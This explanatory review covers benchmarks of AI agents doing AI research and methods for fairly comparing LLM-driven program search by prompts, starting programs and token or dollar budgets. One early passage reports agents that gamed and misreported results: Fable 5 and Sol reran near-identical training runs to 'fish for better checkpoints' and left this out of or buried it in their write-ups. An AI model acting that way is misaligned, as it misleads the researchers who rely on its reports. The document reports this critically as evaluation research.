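In all these tasks, an agent can earn a good score with small improvements and known techniques. Epoch AI's InnovationEval instead tests whether an agent can develop a new training method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of GPU time.

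On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the part that counted as a change of method achieved only 15%, and even this seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which raises a score by luck alone. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

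Thinking of the method was only part of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose work evidently drew on the SDPO paper, rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, but still fell short of the published result. Fable 5 also fell short of that result in a separate test that supplied the paper's text.

InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, SDPO, and published methods are likely to be ones that worked. The 15% figure therefore compares the agents with a human success, a harder standard than typical human work. Owen and Bye do not report how often human researchers would match SDPO if they started from the same code with the same 3,000 hours.

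Shadow evaluations go further because they give the agent no metric to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when tabular data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, GPU time and web access to write a paper on each question. The original authors reviewed its papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

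The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault themselves. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, often for the same faults that the authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never went back to look for a better approach, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

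A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness failed in similar ways, except that it used up its budget in just over two days. An agent can thus manage a budget badly by spending too little or too much, and the same limit may affect two systems very differently.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they released the reviews so that others can check the grades. The agents had to produce a paper even if they had nothing to publish, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. These points could change a grade slightly but are unlikely to turn a 1 or a 2 into an acceptance.

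### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the ability to decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it, separately from other parts of research. The tested model describes experiments in words, and a second model, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include selecting training data and modelling human preferences. Each run has 40 hours of computing on one GPU. The researcher, whether a person or a model, sees validation scores, but a hidden test decides the result.

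Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. The best expert attempt on each task became the standard. Results take the form of a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed / GPU time the model needed,

with both times measured at a score that both reached. If the expert's final score took 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the multiplier is 2. Recent models are compared with Opus 5.0 first, and a conversion then puts the result in terms of the experts.

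Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, meaning it reached comparable results with less than half the computing. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because multipliers varied so much between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, and excluding it for everyone lowered the multiplier only to 2.25. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

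On tasks of this length, skilful use of existing ideas was enough for both the model and the experts, and the model won without inventing anything. Another language model examined 540 final submissions by 18 models and found no component that was absent from the published literature. The experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a known technique.

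Opus 5.0 also did worse without a clear score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring rule, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The experts had the score available, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts working without it.

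### How all these results can be true

The results seem to conflict. One agent beats experts at choosing experiments, while others get 15% of the way to a human method or write papers that experts reject. Differences between the models explain only a little of this. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not clearly different from the best experts, but it failed both shadow evaluations, falling far below the required standard.

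More of the difference comes from what the benchmarks compare the agents with. TasteVal compares them with people who had the same 40 hours of GPU time. InnovationEval compares them with a finished method that succeeded, and AI4AI-Bench measures their distance from an optimum that may be impossible to reach. Nobody has tested TasteVal's experts on the other two benchmarks, and they might well score low there too.

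| Task | Standard of comparison | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | Earlier versions of the script | Whether a change helps larger models or longer training |
| AIRS-Bench | Best published result | Whether the method is new |
| AI4AI-Bench | Original method and theoretical optimum | How well a person would do in the same time |
| MLS-Bench | Best human method supplied | Deciding which part of a system to improve |
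| AutoResearchExam | Strong reference solution | Devising a measure of progress |
| TasteVal | Best expert with the same GPU time | Writing the code, and research on many GPUs |
| InnovationEval | One successful human method | How often people would succeed with the same resources |
| Shadow evaluations | Acceptance at a leading conference | Choosing the question |

The tasks themselves account for the remaining difference. When there is a reliable score and known techniques are enough, an agent can try something, see whether the score improves and continue. In the shadow evaluations, it had to decide whether an experiment was large enough to rule out an idea, and whether a paper was good enough to stop working on. TasteVal offers some direct evidence that agents are weaker at this kind of judgement. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a result varied between identical runs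 and later ignored any single gain smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

The agents in InnovationEval had a score and still made little progress, so a missing score cannot be the whole explanation. That task required a large gain over an already strong method, and the usual adjustments and combinations did not produce one. A high score on AutoResearchExam or TasteVal is therefore good evidence that an agent can improve a measured result efficiently, but weak evidence that it can invent a method or carry out a research project alone.

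## Giving every system the same model, prompt and starting point

A one-sentence hint gave Claude Opus 5 most of the benefit of a full search in Bespoke Labs' experiment, and hints are only one of the things that can differ between two systems. Anyone who wants to compare search methods has to hold all of these equal:

- The model and its settings, such as how much it may reason before answering. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessTTT*, list OpenEvolve's score on 26 circles as 1.173 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and 2.629 with Claude Opus 4.6.
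- The task prompt, with any hints, examples or target score.
- The starting program.
- The problem formulation, meaning the form a solution must take and the range of solutions a program may consider.
- The evaluator, including its tolerance and time limit. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, saw a particularly large improvement when they let programs run for 20 seconds instead of 5.
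- The tools, such as software libraries, web access and a place to test code before submitting it.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tests whether elaborate search still beats simple sampling when most of these conditions are equal. It compares established systems with two baselines in four domains.

### The two baselines

One baseline, independent sampling, sends the same prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 2,000 times in the mathematical tests. Each reply is a complete program that may run for up to five minutes, and the best result counts. No program influences another, so they can all run at once.

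The other baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, shows the model some earlier work:

1. Ask for 20 programs with the same prompt.
2. Run them and keep those that work.
3. For each new program, pick three of the working programs at random and add their code and scores to the prompt.
4. After 20 new programs, return to step 2, using only the latest generation.
5. After ten generations, discard everything and start again. Six such trials produce 1,200 programs.

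The random choice in step 3 ignores the scores, so a poor program that runs is as likely to appear in the prompt as the best one. If this baseline beats independent sampling, the gain probably comes from showing the model working code and its scores, since the harness does not favor better programs as parents.

### Nine mathematical problems at $20 each

The main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve's code is private. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and the same minimal prompt, which contained the task and the checker but no advice. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem, enough for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve generations. ShinkaEvolve's published run on the circle problem had cost about $12.

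Four of the nine problems appeared earlier: circle packing, Heilbronn triangles, kissing numbers and minimum overlap. The autocorrelation and uncertainty problems each require a function that gives the best bound on a constant in an inequality. The distance problem is to place 16 points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest is as low as possible. The last problem is to find a set of whole numbers with many more distinct differences than sums. Arrows show whether higher or lower is better.

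| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation ↓ | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation ↑ | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty ↓ | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap ↓ | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences ↑ | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
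| Distance ratio ↓ | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points ↑ | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, dimension 11 ↑ | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles ↑ | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Gideoni and colleagues report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and that sequential sampling did so on six, but each count includes two ties. Independent sampling won two problems and lost five, so ShinkaEvolve did better here. Sequential sampling won four and lost three, which is close to even. One of the wins for both baselines was 438 spheres to ShinkaEvolve's 402, but people had already reached 592, so it is weak evidence of which method would find something new.

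The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. OpenEvolve often crashed with the Gemini models, so Gideoni and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. OpenEvolve's best packing scored 2.541, the same as the simple grid with one small circle in a gap.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem because the experiments were expensive. In a separate test on circle packing, only one of three runs with the minimal prompt found the best-known packing, so another run could have turned its narrow win there into a loss, or improved its results on other problems. Deliberate unfairness to ShinkaEvolve seems unlikely, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which made it, and ShinkaEvolve's lead developer helped with the runs.

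Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. This comparison is much weaker because nobody outside Google DeepMind knows AlphaEvolve's budget for each problem, and its models were older. Gideoni and colleagues sensibly left this comparison out of their rankings.

### Hints that help one system and hurt another

ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes expert advice. It gives the best-known sum, warns against a purely hexagonal layout and suggests standard optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing in all three runs with this prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to be sure of the effect. If the prompts made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, there would still be a one in five chance that those four included all three runs with the expert prompt.

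A clearer example comes from *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which AlphaEvolve searched for the smallest Nikodym set in a finite plane of q² points. Every point of the plane must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q log q. The researchers then told it that a set leaving out about q^(3/2) points was possible, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually reached the full amount. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the hint raised the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to about a million. Since a target score is also a hint, either every system should be given it or none should.

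Using the same prompt for every system does not always make the comparison neutral. Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt to their two baselines on a circle-packing problem, and both did worse than without it. Independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's from 2.6359 to 2.621. They suspect the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make, though chance could also explain drops of this size. Independent sampling did reach the best-known packing within 1,000 samples when they gave it a different kind of help, an exact routine for computing the largest radii.

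An experimenter can test for this by running every system with every prompt. With two systems and two prompts, that means four sets of runs. If the system that scores higher changes with the prompt, neither system has the better search in general.

### Changing the formulation

In the uncertainty problem, each candidate function is a weighted sum of standard polynomials multiplied by a bell curve. The usual formulation has three weights to choose. With this formulation, AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more polynomials and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the one found with the old formulation.

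Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the search space limits how well a method can do, and that simple and complex methods reach that limit about equally well. The uncertainty problem favours this view because almost any competent optimiser can choose three weights well. On the second autocorrelation problem, where a function may have any number of steps, ShinkaEvolve did clearly better than both baselines. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the function to ten steps, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 0.868 and 0.867. A small search space can therefore hide a real difference between search methods.

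They also capped each circle's radius at 0.1 and report that all three methods then scored 2.514. This is probably a misprint for 2.541, since the grid with one small extra circle obeys the cap and scores 2.541.

The scoring rule is also part of the formulation. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, AlphaEvolve made faster progress when its score depended on the distances between cylinders than when the score was the number of touching pairs. Two systems given the same problem but different scoring rules are therefore not on equal terms.

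### Agent scaffolds, programming contests and Kaggle

A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times and combines its answers. In this domain, the methods had to design scaffolds in which GPT-4.1-nano answers questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, with at most ten calls per question. Each method chose its best scaffold using the 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times, and was then tested on the 2025 questions.

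Every method's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on the new questions. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model five or ten times and takes the most common answer lost only about five points and beat them all. The search methods had mostly picked scaffolds that scored well on a small test by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the chosen scaffolds ten times, the chance that ShinkaEvolve's would beat independent sampling's was 49%. After independent sampling was changed to retest its most promising candidates before choosing one, it found a better scaffold, about as good as the hand-written one with ten answers.

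The systems in this part of the study used different models. ShinkaEvolve designed its scaffolds with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, independent sampling used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an older system, ADAS, used GPT-4o. This makes the ranking of the search methods less reliable, but the warning about small tests still applies.

The programming contests came from ALE-Bench LITE, a set of ten hard optimisation problems. Lange and colleagues had earlier started ShinkaEvolve from another agent's best programs, and Gideoni and colleagues broadly followed their set-up. Each method generated 50 programs per problem, and each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten problems. This may be because ShinkaEvolve builds its programs one after another, so an unpromising early direction can use up many of the 50 programs.

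In the machine-learning domain, each method had 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten past Kaggle competitions. The baselines were compared with AIDE, a system designed for such competitions. They needed an extra step here that let the model fix programs that crashed, because first attempts almost never ran. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, some by tiny margins, and independent sampling beat it on two. Across the two domains, independent sampling lost clearly in one and narrowly in the other, while sequential sampling stayed competitive in both.

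Gideoni and colleagues expect their results to hold at much larger budgets, and cite the basic proof-writing agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues as support. But that agent cost more than the elaborate one on the harder problems, and saving money on such problems is a main reason for building a more elaborate search.

### Starting programs

A starting program can carry as much information as a prompt. Ma and colleagues found this when they compared HarnessTTT, which trains one model to write harnesses for another, with two rivals on the second autocorrelation problem. The rivals had scored about 0.947, compared with 0.934 for HarnessTTT, but they had started from a much better program. So Ma and colleagues ran HarnessTTT for 15 rounds from each of two starting programs. Its score rose from 0.896 to 0.922 with its usual program and from 0.909 to 0.930 with a stronger one taken from one of the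 rivals. The better start helped, but HarnessTTT still finished well below 0.947, so the starting program explains only part of the gap, unless these single runs were unlucky.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports a more thorough test, using programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services as signal quality changes. Every method had the same model, task prompt and evaluator, and ten runs of 64 proposals each. The starting scores below are for the hardest of the 16 simulated cases used in the search, while the final scores are averages over 200 new cases.

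| Method | Score of starting program | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | – | 0.158 |
| Evolutionary search from scratch | – | 0.327 |
| Evolutionary search from a fixed-threshold rule | −0.048 | 0.529 |
| Evolutionary search from a short greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.608 |
| Evolutionary search from a prompted program | 0.297 | 0.436 |
| Evolutionary search from an expert's rule | 0.541 | 0.677 |
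| Evolutionary search from an earlier winner | 0.678 | 0.712 |

Evolutionary search beat independent sampling here by about twice the standard error of the difference, which is good evidence against any claim that independent sampling is always enough. Yet adding the fixed-threshold rule raised the final score by more than switching from sampling to evolutionary search did. Although the rule worked badly as a program, it gave the search a formula it could use, relating signal quality to data rate, that the task prompt leaves out.

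A higher-scoring starting program did not always lead to better results. The 40-line greedy rule started with a lower score than the 134-line prompted program but led to much better results. A fair comparison therefore requires giving both systems the same starting program, not just programs with equal scores.

Even when the starting program is the same, luck in the first few proposals can affect the rest of a run. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) found that the scores of the first 15 proposals tended to predict the final result. The researchers then used part of each budget to make independent edits to the starting program, and started ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and a third harness from the best of these. Final scores rose by 2% to 21% across five tasks, with the total number of tokens unchanged. A new system that includes such a step may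 therefore outperform others because of that step rather than its main search.

*TurboEvolve* (2026) collects a pool of starting programs from separate runs, without picking any by hand, and gives the same pool to every strategy it compares. If a system makes its own starting programs during the comparison, that work should count toward its budget.

### Editing the best program so far

Beck and colleagues propose Hill Sampling, a baseline that selects by score but keeps only one program. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of the current best program, and the evaluator runs each edit once. If the best edit scores at least as high as the current program, it replaces that program. Accepting ties lets the search move between equally good programs.

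With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, Hill Sampling reached 2.635983085 on the circle-packing problem after 14 rounds of 512 edits, or about 7,000 edits in total. Beck and colleagues call this a new record, but it is better described as a tie because it beats the previous one by less than 0.00000001. On minimum overlap, where lower is better, Hill Sampling used another open model and reached 0.380898 after 70 rounds, or about 36,000 edits, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. The method is simple but needs many samples, though Beck and colleagues say they were not trying to minimise the number.

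Beck and colleagues also compared Hill Sampling with repeated sampling, which always edits the original program. Each method had three runs and the same number of model calls. Only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score on the circles. Hill Sampling also had the best run on minimum overlap, but the methods did not differ significantly on sums and differences. Adding islands, a larger archive, deliberate variety or the program's printed output did not significantly improve results on minimum overlap, the only task where they tried all of these additions.

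The simple baseline in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is almost the same method with smaller batches, and none of the paper's 30 harnesses consistently beat it. A new system should therefore have to beat this baseline as well as independent sampling.

Removing the expert prompt and starting code left Hill Sampling's best score on the circles unchanged, whereas ShinkaEvolve seemed to need the advice. One explanation is that Hill Sampling made 12,800 calls in a standard run on this task, many more than ShinkaEvolve could make for $20. With enough attempts, a model may find what a hint would have provided. On minimum overlap, however, removing the starting code made Hill Sampling the worst of the methods tested.

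Starting code can also mislead a system. On the sums and differences problem, the supplied program searched only whole numbers below 250, while the best-known sets contain numbers in the millions. Every method stopped at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. Beck and colleagues then removed the code, described the known solution in the prompt, changed the model and allowed more running time, and the result rose to 99%. Because they made these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

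### When a system should keep its own settings

Strict equality can handicap a system. ShinkaEvolve was not competitive at its default settings in the $20 tests, mainly because its models' reasoning cost too much. Gideoni and colleagues limited that reasoning to 1,024 tokens per call, the same limit as in the baselines, and also changed the number of islands and the number of example programs in the prompt. Keeping the defaults would have made ShinkaEvolve seem worse than it is, even though it would have looked more neutral.

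No harness was best everywhere, so Gupta and colleagues recommend tuning the choice of harness for each model and problem. In a fair comparison, each system gets the same amount of tuning, preferably on tasks excluded from the final result. Otherwise, developers may compare a new system they have tuned for months with a rival system left at its default settings.

Similarly, all systems should have the same libraries and web access, but an agent should keep the tools it builds with them, as long as building them counts towards its budget. The agent in AgentDiscover, for example, starts with an empty folder and fills it with programs it writes to analyse the problem. Removing these programs would remove part of the method under test. On a code-optimisation task scored in processor cycles, Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave every framework Claude Opus 5 and the same budget, and AgentDiscover reached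 the lowest count, 960. The result comes from AgentDiscover's own developers, but it suggests that a system's design can still matter when the model is the same.

Someone choosing between complete products mainly needs to equalise the task, the evaluator and the price. Each supplier can then use its preferred model and prompt, and the result measures the whole product. A developer who claims a better search method needs to rerun both systems under the same conditions. *TurboEvolve* treats AlphaEvolve's published scores only as a reference because no public version was available to rerun. Google Cloud's commercial service may now make such reruns possible, though not necessarily with the models that produced the original results.

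## Choosing the unit in which the budget is counted

Two systems can have the same budget in one unit and very different budgets in another. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems on twelve symbolic-regression problems from LLM-SRBench, all with the same language model and a cap of 1,000 model calls per problem. In the AgenticEvolve system, agents run their own experiments on the data before they submit a formula, and the comparison also includes a version without those experiments. The table gives totals from one run on each problem. A formula with negligible extra terms can still count as correct.

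| System | Correct formulas | Evaluator runs | Model calls | Cost of model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 11 | 316 | 4,939 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 6 | 3,988 | 7,809 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 6 | 83 | 5,496 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 12,000 | 12,000 | $111.34 |

LLM-SR made about 2.4 times as many calls to the model as AgenticEvolve but cost 17 times as much. It gave the model no tools for testing ideas, and the model instead reasoned at length in every call. SR-Scientist ran the evaluator only 83 times but used its data-analysis tool 5,421 times. AgenticEvolve ran the evaluator almost four times as often as SR-Scientist but cost slightly less.

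### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it leaves out | When it is the real limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | Prompt length, retries, private tests | A person has to review each candidate |
| Evaluator runs | Model costs, private tests | Each run trains a model or needs scarce equipment |
| Model calls | Length of each call | The supplier caps the number of requests |
| Tokens | Price differences, evaluator time | All systems use one model under a token allowance |
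| Money | Waiting time | Someone is choosing between complete systems |
| Wall-clock time | Number of machines, total spending | There is a deadline |

In circle packing, an evaluator run usually takes seconds, so model calls account for most of the cost. When each candidate trains a model, GPU time can cost much more than tokens. In AI4AI-Bench, the final training can take 12 hours on one GPU. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is $24 per candidate, so ten cents' worth of tokens hardly matters. In such cases, the experimenter should give each system the same GPU time, as TasteVal does.

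A system can also use less of one resource by using more of another. *EvoAlloc* (2026) describes a system that skips full evaluation for some proposals so it can examine more proposals. It used more tokens than ShinkaEvolve for the same number of full evaluations. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resources each full evaluation requires.

Wall-clock time depends heavily on how much work runs in parallel. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran four agents at once and finished one search in 17 hours. They estimate that a single agent would have needed 64 hours. Independent sampling gains even more from extra machines because all its samples can run at once.

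### What a proposal costs in tokens

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, an October 2026 study from IBM Research, measured how much proposals differ in the number of tokens they use. It tested OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve with GPT-5 mini on five tasks: circle packing, the Heilbronn triangle problem, scheduling work for language-model servers (PRISM), planning cheap data broadcasts over a network (Cloudcast) and ordering database transactions. Each strategy ran 40 times on each task, with 200 iterations per run, for a total of 600 runs. The baseline was 8,000 independent samples per task.

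| Strategy | Tokens per proposal | Model calls per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 22,985 | 1.29 |
| EvoX | 26,992 | 1.82 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,907 | 1.52 |
| Independent sampling | 4,064 to 6,050 | 1.00 |

The figures for the three evolutionary strategies are averages over the tasks. For a single strategy on a single task, the number of tokens per proposal ranged from about 16,000 to 39,000.

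An evolutionary prompt includes the program to edit and material from the archive. Both grow during a run, so later prompts use more tokens, while the prompt for an independent sample stays the same length. Retries and calls to plan the next step also use tokens without adding a proposal.

### Converting equal proposals into equal tokens

Suppose a published table gives AdaEvolve, OpenEvolve and independent sampling 200 proposals each on the Heilbronn problem. There, a proposal costs 34,121 tokens with AdaEvolve and 17,990 with OpenEvolve. A sample costs about 4,100, which follows from the study's average ratio of 6.0 between a proposal and a sample on this task. If system A made n_A proposals at an average cost of c_A tokens, then system B can make

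n_B = n_A × c_A / c_B

proposals for the same number of tokens.

| System | Tokens for 200 proposals | Proposals for 6.82 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 6.82 million | 200 |
| OpenEvolve | 3.60 million | 379 |
| Independent sampling | 0.82 million | about 1,660 |

A fair comparison at AdaEvolve's budget would therefore read OpenEvolve's best-so-far curve at 379 proposals and the sampling curve at about 1,660.

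This conversion is only approximate, because an average doesn't reflect how prompts grow during a run. Suppose the number of tokens per proposal rises steadily from 12,000 at the start of a run to 34,000 at the 200th and last proposal. The average is 23,000, but the first 100 proposals average only 17,500, so the run has used 38% of its tokens after half of its proposals. Adding up the logged tokens of every call gives an exact conversion.

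### Evolutionary search and sampling at equal tokens

The IBM study made the exact conversion for all 600 runs, after removing scoring exploits and splitting each budget across whatever number of runs worked best. The table shows the score of evolutionary search divided by that of independent sampling, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three strategies.

| Task | Ratio at equal proposals | Ratio at equal tokens |
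|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal numbers of tokens, evolutionary search beat sampling by 23% to 28% on the three Heilbronn pairs (a pair is one strategy on one task). On the other 12 pairs its advantage was 5% or less, and on one of them sampling was slightly ahead.

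The unit also affects the order of the evolutionary strategies. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve's ratio was slightly higher than OpenEvolve's at equal proposals (1.32 vs. 1.31) but lower at equal tokens (1.23 vs. 1.27). AdaEvolve uses more tokens per proposal, so a budget counted in proposals gives it more tokens. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither order is certain.

Counting model calls instead of proposals hardly helps, because calls also differ in length. The mean ratio over the 15 pairs was 1.085 at equal proposals, 1.083 at equal calls and 1.069 at equal tokens.

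These means also show that the choice of unit explains only a small part of the result. Evolutionary search was within 5% of sampling on 11 of the 15 pairs at equal proposals and on 12 at equal tokens. Sampling gained little from its extra attempts because it had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of samples raised its best score by 3.6% on Cloudcast, 1.4% on Heilbronn and less than 0.5% on the other three tasks.

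An advantage below 5% can still be important. In circle packing, the record score is only 1.04 times that of the simple grid with one extra circle.

The comparison also stops at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs used, because the pool of samples was too small to go further. Evolutionary search was still improving at that point and sampling had almost levelled off, so a larger budget would probably favour evolutionary search more.

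The size of the advantage also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolutionary search won by 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and by 1% to 7% on circle packing, much as before. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, evolutionary search had a mean ratio of 1.30 at equal tokens and 1.31 at equal proposals, so the change of unit made almost no difference. On Cloudcast, the two methods had been about level when run with GPT-5 mini, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the ratio rose to between 1.53 and 1.59.

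### From tokens to money

Two runs that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, because suppliers charge more for output than for input and discount cached input, which is prompt text they have recently processed. Independent samples have short prompts, so a larger share of their tokens is billed at the higher output rate.

Suppose a proposal uses 20,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, while a sample uses 1,000 and 4,000. The proposal uses 4.6 times as many tokens. But if an output token costs six times as much as an input token, the proposal costs only 1.5 times as much as the sample. A caching discount on the proposal's long prompt would narrow the gap further.

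*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect in a real comparison, where every search had 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 per problem. On ten programming-contest problems, independent sampling cost $6.11 per problem and their version of ShinkaEvolve cost $3.56. The IBM study counts every token equally, so its results may favor sampling too much if money is the limit. It suggests multiplying its token counts by current prices, but this requires separate counts for input and output tokens.

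Caching can reverse a ranking by cost. Peng and colleagues also ran AgenticEvolve and OpenEvolve on a task of packing items into bins as they arrive. AgenticEvolve repeatedly sends its growing conversation to the model, and 99% of its input is cached.

| Model | Price of cached input, as a share of normal input | AgenticEvolve, cost per run | OpenEvolve, cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2% | $1.08 | $3.06 |
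| Qwen3.8-Flash | 11% | $3.69 | $1.10 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20% | $4.48 | $0.69 |

AgenticEvolve costs less than OpenEvolve with DeepSeek but more with Qwen and GLM. Answer length also contributes to this difference. In OpenEvolve, DeepSeek wrote 15,000 to 27,000 output tokens per call, while GLM wrote fewer than 5,000. With the same number of evaluator runs, AgenticEvolve found better programs than OpenEvolve with all three models. At equal cost, it still found better programs with DeepSeek and Qwen, but the two systems performed about equally with GLM on this task.

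Token prices also differ between models. Ishibashi and colleagues paid an average of $9.77 per million tokens for one OpenAI coding model and $1.05 for a smaller one. A comparison across models therefore needs to count the budget in money, and to report the token counts and the date of the prices so that readers can update the figures.

Someone who runs an open model on their own machines pays for GPU time instead, including idle time. In one such test on the minimum-overlap problem, *TurboEvolve* reports about 8 hours of active GPU time per run but 33 hours of reserved time.

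### Matching and managing a dollar budget

*TurboEvolve* uses money as the unit of its main comparison. Its system asks the model for up to seven programs in one call, so it pays for the shared prompt only once. With a 10,000-token prompt and 2,000-token programs, seven separate calls would use 84,000 tokens, while one joint call would use 24,000.

TurboEvolve's developers ran it five times on each task, until it had evaluated 800 programs (100 for tasks that speed up GPU code). They then gave OpenEvolve, LoongFlow and PartEvo a budget equal to its average spending. The costs include retries and caching discounts but not evaluator time. TurboEvolve had the best top score on 15 of 16 combinations of task and model. The table shows how each system used its budget on circle packing with Gemini 3 Flash.

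| Average per run | TurboEvolve | OpenEvolve | LoongFlow | PartEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of model calls | $1.96 | $1.95 | $1.86 | $1.96 |
| Programs evaluated | 797 | 107 | 73 | 234 |
| Evaluator time (hours) | 0.63 | 0.18 | 1.03 | 0.20 |
| Active wall-clock time (hours) | 1.72 | 0.90 | 3.72 | 1.61 |

TurboEvolve evaluated over seven times as many programs as OpenEvolve for the same money but used more than three times the evaluator time. The extra time is harmless on circle packing but would be a serious drawback if each program trained a model. The developers therefore also matched the systems on other resources, including evaluator time. TurboEvolve came first in 55 of the 64 comparisons for which they had enough data.

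One weakness of this protocol is that the new system's stopping point sets the budget for every system. A rival that improves slowly might overtake the new system with a larger budget. Plotting score against money spent over a range of budgets makes the result less dependent on the stopping point.

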